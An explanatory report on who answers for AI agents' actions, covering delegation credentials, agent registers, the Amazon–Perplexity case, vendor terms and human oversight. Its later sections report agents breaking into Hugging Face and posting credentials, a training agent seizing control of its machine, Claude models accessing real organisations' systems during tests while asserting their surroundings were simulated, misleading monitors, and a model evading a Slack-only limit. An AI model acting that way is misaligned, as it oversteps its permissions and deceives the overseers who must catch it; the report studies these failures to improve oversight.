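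The shared password also makes it hard to establish who placed an order, because the purchasing system records the employee's account whether the order came from the employee, the agent or the sub-agent. An employee may be unable to prove that the sub-agent placed an order, or could place one personally and blame the software. The employee also can't lock out the sub-agent by changing the password without locking out the other agent. If each agent had its own scoped credentials, the employee could revoke only the sub-agent's.

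### What a signed credential proves

The purchasing system in this example belongs to the employee's own company, which can look up who has which limit, but an outside supplier cannot. A signed delegation credential is meant to solve this problem. It is a small digital document that names the person granting authority, the agent receiving it, the scope and the expiry date. The grantor signs it with a private cryptographic key. The agent presents it with its order, and the supplier uses the grantor's public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the terms. The supplier also checks that the credential has not expired or been revoked, and that the order falls within its scope. If the order comes from a sub-agent, the supplier repeats these checks for each delegation in the chain until it reaches a person or an organisation.

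In *Who is the 'I' in AI*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a system of this kind for agents that trade on open networks, where no central authority knows who everyone is. Their delegation layer ties an agent's actions to a human for a limited time. This is meant to stop owners from disowning what their agents did, and agents from overspending or carrying on past their deadline. Two further layers check the agent itself, because a signature identifies only whoever holds the key. One records which model the agent runs on, and the other compares its behaviour with what that model should produce. Without these checks, an owner could obtain a credential for a well-tested model and then quietly replace it with another.

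The scheme's security guarantees rest on stated assumptions, and Ramil and colleagues exclude some threats, including the theft of an employee's credentials. A thief who has an employee's private key can sign a delegation that passes every check, and the record will point to the employee.

Even when nobody has stolen anything, the credential proves only that an act was permitted, not that anyone wanted it. If Fowler had signed a credential that let Operator spend up to $50 on groceries, the $31.43 egg order would have been within its scope, and Instacart would have had good evidence that he consented to a purchase he never asked for. A credential that allowed searching but not buying would have prevented the order, but Fowler would have had to issue another one whenever he wanted Operator to buy groceries, and people who are tired of issuing credentials tend to make them broad.

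A narrower scope can only help so much. A supplier's system can check an amount, a date or a product category, but not whether the buyer already has plenty of eggs or whether a malicious web page has tricked the agent into choosing a particular shop. To resolve a dispute over an act within scope, a forum still needs the original instruction and a log of what the agent did.

### Registers and the work at NIST

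A credential shows what an agent may do but not necessarily why it has that power. An organisation can record the reason in a register of its agents, where every entry gives a named owner, a purpose and an expiry date. The purpose lets a forum compare what an agent did with the reason the organisation approved it. The expiry date makes somebody decide again, perhaps every few months, whether the agent is still needed. In July, a good register could also have helped OpenAI find every copy of the research model it was shutting down.

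In *Who Can Say No*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents follow, should have a named owner. They worry about agents that still follow orders from someone who has since moved on to other work. The owner should be a person rather than a committee, function or job title, and senior enough for the name to mean something, so an organisation could not simply list its most junior engineer. They also want each decision recorded before anyone acts on it, along with any objections and how they were handled.

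Naming one person risks being unfair, because an agent's failure usually has several causes. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the name is there to keep responsibility for a decision from being lost in a committee, and that a review should judge the quality of the decision, not its outcome. They also concede that naming someone achieves nothing unless the record can lead to a correction or a penalty. A register also covers only the agents that people enter in it, and an employee who connects an agent to a work account with a shared password is unlikely to fill in the form.

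The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, is probably best placed to set a common format, but its work is at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asked the industry what information an agent's identity has to include and whether that identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task. It also asked whether the identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organisation, and how companies should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

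The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session listing that still described NIST's demonstration project as planned. NIST then released a summary of the comments. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency now reviews feedback on a rolling basis instead of holding fixed comment periods. Two blog posts by NIST staff followed. Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), published on 27 August, argued that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October, discussed how to design the systems that manage those identities. A company can take ideas from this material, but none of it is a standard that an auditor could hold the company to.

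### Can a user send an agent to a website that objects?

Credentials and registers record the consent of the people who want an agent to act, but the owner of a website that the agent visits may object. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity for letting the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, shop on Amazon.com.

The way the Assistant works proved decisive. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that when a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, for example, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's own computer, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic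 in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal US law against hacking, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Chesney followed a 2016 decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures, about a company that had accessed Facebook's computers with users' consent. The court in that case held that once Facebook had told the company to stop, the company needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. Under this reasoning, an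 agent's continued access may be illegal even if the user has agreed to it, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the injunction on hold and then vacated it on 4 August 2026. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the central passage: the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the judges held that the user accessed the site, with the Assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an AI browser.

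The court therefore never had to decide whether a user's permission can override a platform's refusal. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes, it asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, not whether Perplexity had authorisation. If the user is the visitor, Perplexity needs no permission of its own. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called this reasoning legally and technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

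In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray list breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone else's property) among the claims that may remain. The court also declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the Assistant's actions. If a user sends an agent like the Assistant to a website that objects, the agent's developer will probably not have broken the federal anti-hacking law, but the user may be breaking a contract with the website and could lose the account. According to *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), Amazon's terms already allow it to close such accounts, but nothing in the court record suggests that it has closed any for using the Assistant.

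On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, the legal writer Yona reports. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, the petition argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that an industry association supported Amazon, saying that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had left unclear when operators must answer for their agents. The court denied Amazon's request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands, but it concerned only the temporary order, and the lawsuit is not over.

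The association has a point about uncertainty. The ruling depends on which computer sends the request, and Wu observes that agents are moving away from users' computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer. If it ran the same errand as the Assistant, a court could rule differently, because the judges left open whether a company's control over an agent could count as access in a case with different facts. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, describes the line that a provider must not cross as "undefined and currently invisible".

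Wu would have courts ask for whom the agent is acting, rather than which computer is involved. A court would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's right of access. The website could rebut that presumption by showing that the agent's provider had used the visit for its own purposes. Wu takes this from agency law, under which a representative's authority extends only as far as the task. The website never sees the user's instruction, which makes such use hard to prove, but Wu answers that the website can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence through the lawsuit.

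This is a better test than the location of a computer, because it concerns what the user delegated. It works less well for honest mistakes, such as Operator's purchase of the eggs. Wu writes that a provider leaves the errand when it goes beyond what the user's command requires, and buying eggs goes beyond finding their price. But Wu also says that access remains authorised unless the website can connect it to one of the provider's own objectives, and nothing suggests that the purchase served any objective of OpenAI's. The second version seems better for an anti-hacking law, since an agent that misunderstands its user has not broken into anything. The user would still need some other branch of law to get the money back.

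Some companies are avoiding the problem by agreeing on terms in advance. Wu points to Shopify, whose Agentic Storefronts let agents find products and pay for them through Shopify's checkout, and to a standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe that lets shops sell through agents while remaining the official seller. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, places orders for its customers on other retailers' websites.

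## What does the builder answer for, and what falls to the deployer?

The appeals court in the Amazon case treated Perplexity's Assistant as the user's tool, but the user chose only the task, and Perplexity decided how the Assistant worked. Many agents also have more than one builder, because one company trains the model and another writes the harness. A forum that wants an explanation has to find out who made the relevant decision.

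### Who decides each layer

IMDA lists eight components of an agent, from the model to the logs. For dividing responsibility, five layers are enough.

| Layer | Who usually decides | What that party can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Developer | Which data and rewards shaped the model, and what faults its tests found |
| Harness | Developer, or a separate product company | Which standing instructions and checks surrounded the model |
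| Default permissions | Product company, though the deployer can often change them | Why the agent could act without asking |
| Connected tools | Deployer connects them, tool provider builds them | Why the agent could reach a system, and how the tool handled its request |
| Task | User, or the deployer if the agent starts automatically | What result they wanted |

Different companies can be responsible for different layers of the same product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Breeze, from the business software company HubSpot. HubSpot's customers create agents by filling in templates. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and selects one automatically. An agent's actions need approval by default, but the customer can change this, and agents that start when a database changes can run in the background without approval.

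Suppose a retailer uses an agent like this to tidy its customer records, and the agent merges the records of hundreds of people who share a surname. OpenAI may be able to explain why its model treats similar names as duplicates. HubSpot can explain the template and why the harness didn't limit bulk changes. The retailer has to explain why it switched off approval and let the agent work on live records. The employee who wrote "remove duplicates" can explain what they meant.

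Responsibility also depends on the cause of a failure. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) distinguishes an agent that performs badly from one that an outsider has manipulated and from a tool that malfunctions. One of its examples is a tool that doesn't check whether a user has permission for a privileged action. If the database's own merge function had been faulty, the retailer's questions should have gone to whoever built the database.

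Training is the hardest layer for an outsider to examine. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that to change the timestamp. The training process rewarded the agent. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model from the July tests. A company deploying a model with this history would see only that it was good at finishing tasks.

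A company that holds several roles has to answer in each of them. OpenAI had set the impossible task, the excessive permission and the reward, so it can't refer questions about them to anyone else. The same was true in July, when OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the host of the software service. It had given its agents a shared credential for that service, which let them create their message board without breaking in.

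### One model, two harnesses

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises computers outside its task. It compared the short, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) of its commercial products. With the commercial setup, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x".

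OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs. It credits ChatGPT's harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. "Can drop" may describe the best result, not the typical one. The number of attempts left also depends on the starting rate. If 10% of 30,000 agents tried to break out under the generic instructions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 30. Even 30 could be too many, since in July one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

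If the finding holds up, there is a good argument that it shifts responsibility towards the deployer, because much of the risk would depend on decisions made after training. A company that buys access to a model and runs it with a two-line prompt has made one of those decisions, and it can't blame the model alone for what follows. Codex also has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on a sample of the July activity, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case. A deployer that leaves this mode off should be able to explain why.

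But OpenAI built both the model and the harness, and it had long experience of how its models misbehave. Nobody has shown that a retailer's own harness would work as well. The tendency also came at least partly from training, and the harness restrained it without removing it. A deployer can guard only against tendencies it knows about, and OpenAI learned how far this one had developed when it reviewed its training records after the break-in.

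For now, the argument for the developer's responsibility is stronger. A developer that knows its model behaves much better inside a particular harness should tell its customers so, and tell them which parts of the harness make the difference. OpenAI's report discloses the improvement but doesn't identify the parts responsible. A customer that has both pieces of information meets the condition of knowledge and should answer for the consequences if it removes the protection.

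### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer that changes a system can take over its builder's legal duties. The Act places most duties on a system's "provider", roughly the company that builds it and puts it on the market. The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a European Commission website. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment. A deployer becomes the provider of such a system if it does any of the following:

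- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

For example, a company that buys a general-purpose office agent and uses it to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model or the harness.

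The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help. Under amendments made in 2026, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, all of which a deployer needs to explain a model it did not train. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the product's terms could therefore leave the hiring company with a provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them, in which case it would do better to buy a different agent.

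Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its model and tools on the information and technical access they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

None of this has been tested in practice. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the European think tank CERRE, legislators have postponed the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, and the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which should settle whether replacing a harness can count as such a modification. Even then, Article 25 will not apply to most agents that buy groceries or edit code, because those uses are not normally high-risk.

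A separate test applies to companies that modify a general-purpose model itself. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Computation is easier to measure than behaviour, but this threshold doesn't cover a new system prompt, which requires no training. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the prompt and harness can change an agent's behaviour a hundredfold.

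### What builders disclose

Before a deployer takes on any of these duties, it needs to know what the builder has tested. Staufer and colleagues looked for that information on 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be publicly available, useful for general tasks and able to act with limited supervision. It also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a developer of some size or standing. The sample contains 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

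The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The information runs to 31 December 2025, so it excludes anything companies have published since the Hugging Face break-in.

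| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Refers to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| No safety framework found | 10 |
| No security or compliance standards found | 5 |
| Runs a bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Safety evaluation of the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| No internal safety results published | 25 |
| Third-party testing documented | 3 |

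Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields were blank. Business platforms had the highest share missing, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. This is unfortunate because customers of business platforms have the most to configure themselves. Seven of the 13 platforms describe guardrails that the customer can set up but document no way of containing the agent.

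A blank entry means the researchers found nothing public, but the company may still have done the work. A large customer might see test results under a confidentiality agreement, but a small business or a person harmed by the agent usually can't. HubSpot, for instance, discloses that an outside firm tested Breeze's security, but not how the firm did so or what it found.

The most worrying finding is that only four agents have evaluations of their own. Most companies in the sample build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and can point to safety tests those developers ran. If a harness can change behaviour as much as OpenAI reports, a test of the model alone is poor evidence about the product a customer buys.

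### Singapore's framework and the vendors' terms

Singapore advises deployers to demand the missing information. The government launched IMDA's framework at Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and developers take on duties under it mainly when their customers insist.

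IMDA suggests that senior leaders in the deploying organisation decide which uses to permit and what data agents may access. Product teams would design, test and monitor the agents, and security teams would set minimum protections and look for weaknesses. Employees who use the agents would attend training, follow the rules and report faults. The organisation should also give its users enough information to hold it accountable.

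IMDA advises deployers that use outside suppliers to settle obligations in the contract, including security and performance guarantees. The deployer should also ask for a log of the agent's tool calls and for credentials limited to each agent. If the supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider another product, build its own, or keep the agent away from sensitive data. A bank may have the bargaining power to get such terms, but a small firm will probably accept the supplier's standard contract.

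Those terms put most of the responsibility on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover its autonomous agents, which it calls "dots", and related features. The customer is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf" and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". The customer must also take any payment errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, a log of changes to the document, lists these clauses among the recent additions.

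Under these terms, Fowler would be responsible for the $31.43 egg purchase and would have to dispute the charge with his card issuer. Yet OpenAI admitted that its own confirmation prompt had failed. Consumer law may limit the effect of such a clause, but a customer who reads it could easily conclude that complaining to OpenAI is pointless.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has similar terms. It makes consumers "responsible for all activity under the account". Its terms of May 2026, which ConductAtlas (2026) quotes, also require users to cover Anthropic's losses from certain claims. This indemnity extends to "the Actions" as well as use of the service. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* let business customers use third-party features on the condition that "Anthropic is not responsible for them".

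Older contract wording covers agents less clearly. The AI company xAI's enterprise terms make a customer responsible for "any and all actions taken by Customer or its Permitted Users". An agent is neither, so a customer could argue that the clause doesn't cover an action nobody requested. OpenAI's newer wording avoids this problem by explicitly including the agents' actions.

OpenAI offers its business customers an indemnity against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity does not apply if the customer disabled relevant safety features, or if the claim concerns output the customer combined with another company's products. It also excludes test versions of products. The service terms contain no similar promise to cover a deleted database or an unwanted purchase, though a large customer might negotiate one.

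IMDA and the vendors agree that the deployer should set limits and watch the agent. IMDA also wants the supplier to provide information and controls in return, but the vendors' clauses on agents deal almost entirely with the customer's responsibilities. Those clauses also bind only the people who accept them. Hugging Face had not agreed to be responsible for what OpenAI's agents did to it, and the courts must decide what a vendor owes to an outsider like that.

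### Should the deployer answer first?

Many people think the deployer should be the first to answer when an agent does harm. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) attributes this view to regulators, without naming any. The case for it is that the deployer decides whether to use an agent at all, what to connect it to and how much it may do unchecked. The deployer is also easier to find. The retailer's customers know its name, but not which company trained the model that merged their records.

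Deployers can object that they can neither inspect the model nor change it. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made on a business platform as a joint product in which neither the platform nor its customer fully sees or controls the other's part. A Breeze customer, for example, can't choose a model from another developer. Elsayed and Jones, who work for the governance software company Credo AI, interviewed ten specialists and found that deployers struggle to oversee every agent they run. Some companies have thousands of agents. The finding is easy to believe, though Credo AI has a commercial interest in it.

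Both sides are right about different stages of an inquiry. A forum should question the deployer first, because the deployer knows what the agent was for and can supply the logs. The deployer should answer fully for the permissions it granted and any warning it ignored. If it can't explain what the model or the harness did, the forum should be able to put the remaining questions to the builder. If only deployers had to answer, builders would have little reason to find or disclose faults like the probing that OpenAI's training rewarded.

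The vendors' consumer terms put more responsibility on customers than the deployer-first view supports. When somebody asks ChatGPT agent to buy groceries, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, as it was for Fowler's eggs. Under that view, OpenAI would therefore be responsible, at least for everything except the task and the accounts that the customer chose to share.

Some failures will remain unexplained even when everyone cooperates. If neither OpenAI nor HubSpot could work out why the agent merged those customer records, the retailer should still have to repair them, because it chose to use an agent on live data when it could not explain the agent's behaviour. The retailer might then try to recover the cost from its suppliers, under contracts it probably accepted without negotiating.

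## Who was meant to supervise the agent, and could they?

Only the retailer's staff could have prevented the damage when its agent merged hundreds of customer records. They could have approved each merge beforehand, watched the agent work and interrupted it, or checked the database afterwards. A company that promises "human oversight" may mean any of these, and some prevent harm much better than others.

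Approval before each action is the strictest form of supervision. The agent proposes each step and waits for a person to agree, so it can work only as fast as that person reads. Under live monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches, or while software watches and alerts a person, who can then intervene. This suits long tasks if someone notices problems before they cause harm. Review afterwards means examining the records of finished work, which cannot prevent the first mistake but may prevent a second. Many products combine these forms. Operator, for example, was supposed to get approval for purchases and required live monitoring on banking sites.

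Whichever form a deployer chooses, a supervisor can do the job only with five things: time, information, competence, authority and a working means of intervention. An employee who sees only "Remove duplicates: proceed?" has the authority and means to stop the agent, but can't tell that it is about to merge the records of hundreds of different people. An employee watching forty agents may have excellent information about each but no time to read it. OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June knew which test had caused the alert, but may not have had the authority to end the test.

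The people who design an agent largely decide whether its supervisor will have these things. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. If an agent doesn't stop and ask, somebody decided that it didn't have to, and a forum can ask that person why.

### Do people catch dangerous actions?

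Some of the best evidence on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which it calls approval fatigue.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this figure does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which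 would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the number blocked only slightly, to 943, and let 110 through.

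Real users may do better, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify a change to its product. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be easy to recognise as dangerous. The fall in refusals during a session is harder to attribute to the artificial conditions, because they were equally artificial at the beginning and the end.

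People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of them are probably rejecting safe plans as a matter of taste, but a rejection shows that the user has at least read the plan.

As users gain experience, many stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 used Claude Code. New users let about 20% of their sessions run with full automatic approval, compared with more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to around 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users change strategy, letting the agent work and stepping in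 when they see a need.

That reading is plausible, and it would mean that these users have moved from approving actions to watching the agent as it works. But the interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. Someone who often interrupts to correct the agent's style could still miss a command that deletes a database. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Some users do not supervise individual actions at all. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

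### Who supervises when the approver is a program?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In this mode, a classifier can block the agent, which goes back to asking the user only after being blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Many governance executives also want automated checks. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 of them, 80.2% rated automated safeguards that block an agent for breaking policy as critical or highly critical.

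Some evidence suggests that the change also helps in real use. Anthropic examined sessions its safety systems had already flagged and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were not a random sample, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the users or their work.

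A classifier can't be held accountable for the actions it fails to block. When auto mode lets a destructive command through, the user never saw it and can't fairly be blamed for approving it, though they may still have to explain why the agent had access to the database. Anthropic has to explain the classifier, because it built the classifier and made it the default. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but a user who is no longer asked about each command has to anticipate those changes in order to review them.

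Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all activity under the account. A forum that applies such a clause should consider what the company now knows. A developer that has measured a 5% refusal rate after 50 prompts can't reasonably claim that it expected later prompts to protect anyone. The same argument applies to other developers, since they can read the result too.

### The safety driver in Tempe

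Live monitoring requires a person to stay alert during long periods when nothing goes wrong. The best-known failure of this kind happened on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

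The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her mobile phone. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

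The NTSB also faulted Uber for assessing the risks of its testing poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively, and having no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Some months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which left nobody to notice that the driver was looking down.

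In March 2019, the prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. Police said she had been streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another phone. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, but only Vasquez faced a criminal penalty.

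The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described this pattern in older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having limited control over the system, which protects the system and the company that built it.

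The obvious reply is that a negligent supervisor is still at fault, even if Uber managed her badly. Vasquez had a brake, a steering wheel, the authority to use them and a clear duty to watch. She did not know that Herzberg was in the road, but only because she wasn't looking.

Elish's argument still holds after this reply, because it applies even when the operator is at fault. The problem is that an inquiry may end once it has found a careless person. Uber gave Vasquez a monotonous task, removed the colleague who could have kept her alert and seldom checked whether she was doing it. Those were separate failures by people with more authority than she had, and her guilt doesn't make them less responsible.

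A forum can separate the two kinds of failure by asking whether an attentive and competent person in the same position would have prevented the harm. In Tempe, the NTSB thought such a person probably would have, so some of the blame belongs to the driver. The answer is less clear for someone who approves a dangerous command after a long series of harmless ones, as 910 of the 1,053 testers did in Anthropic's experiment. When about six in seven people fail at a task, its design is a better explanation than the character of any one of them.

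### Anthropic's unattended tests

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed test runs that few people could have watched attentively throughout, because each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. In three separate tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments, had left the internet connection open.

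Nobody noticed the three incidents at the time, the earliest of which was in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

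The information had therefore been available for months, and finding it took about a day once somebody had a reason to look. Anthropic had the authority and the means to stop the tests, but no supervisor was looking at the right records. Irregular could also have checked the connection or the logs, but Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits Anthropic to making repairs without admitting legal fault, and it avoids an argument between two companies that could each have prevented the harm.

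Even the deliberate search in July missed a set of transcripts. In September, Anthropic reported that these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity. No group of people could read that many transcripts, so at this scale reviewing them afterwards also depends on AI.

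An AI reviewer can be misled by what the model under review writes. Anthropic tested newly built monitors on the incidents it had studied in depth, and the monitors designed to review activity afterwards missed the case that worried the company most. The model in that case kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's staff had also given similar statements too much weight in July, when they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September, they withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly to finish their tasks.

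Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic found that people checking its training environments had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. A supervisor also can't count on the model to stop itself. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

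Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors its evaluations in real time. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. Because the agent has already been stopped by then, a slow human response delays testing but does not give the agent more time to do damage.

Outsiders still depend heavily on Anthropic's account. The company told Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incidents. Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the most worrying case and agreed to an investigation by METR, which will have access to many more transcripts and to staff.

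### OpenAI's suspended model

OpenAI had a more encouraging experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, reports that a limited group inside the company used the model under monitoring. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI had not predicted from earlier tests. Once, it had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company used, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website.

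OpenAI suspended access to the model. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks each session as a whole. Checking each action separately isn't enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. If the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and ask the user to review it more closely. OpenAI then restored limited access.

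When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It gives no numbers. The user also makes the final decision and can let the model continue if the alarm seems false. OpenAI says it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions. That should help with fatigue, but a user who wants the task finished may not be the best person to judge whether an alarm is false.

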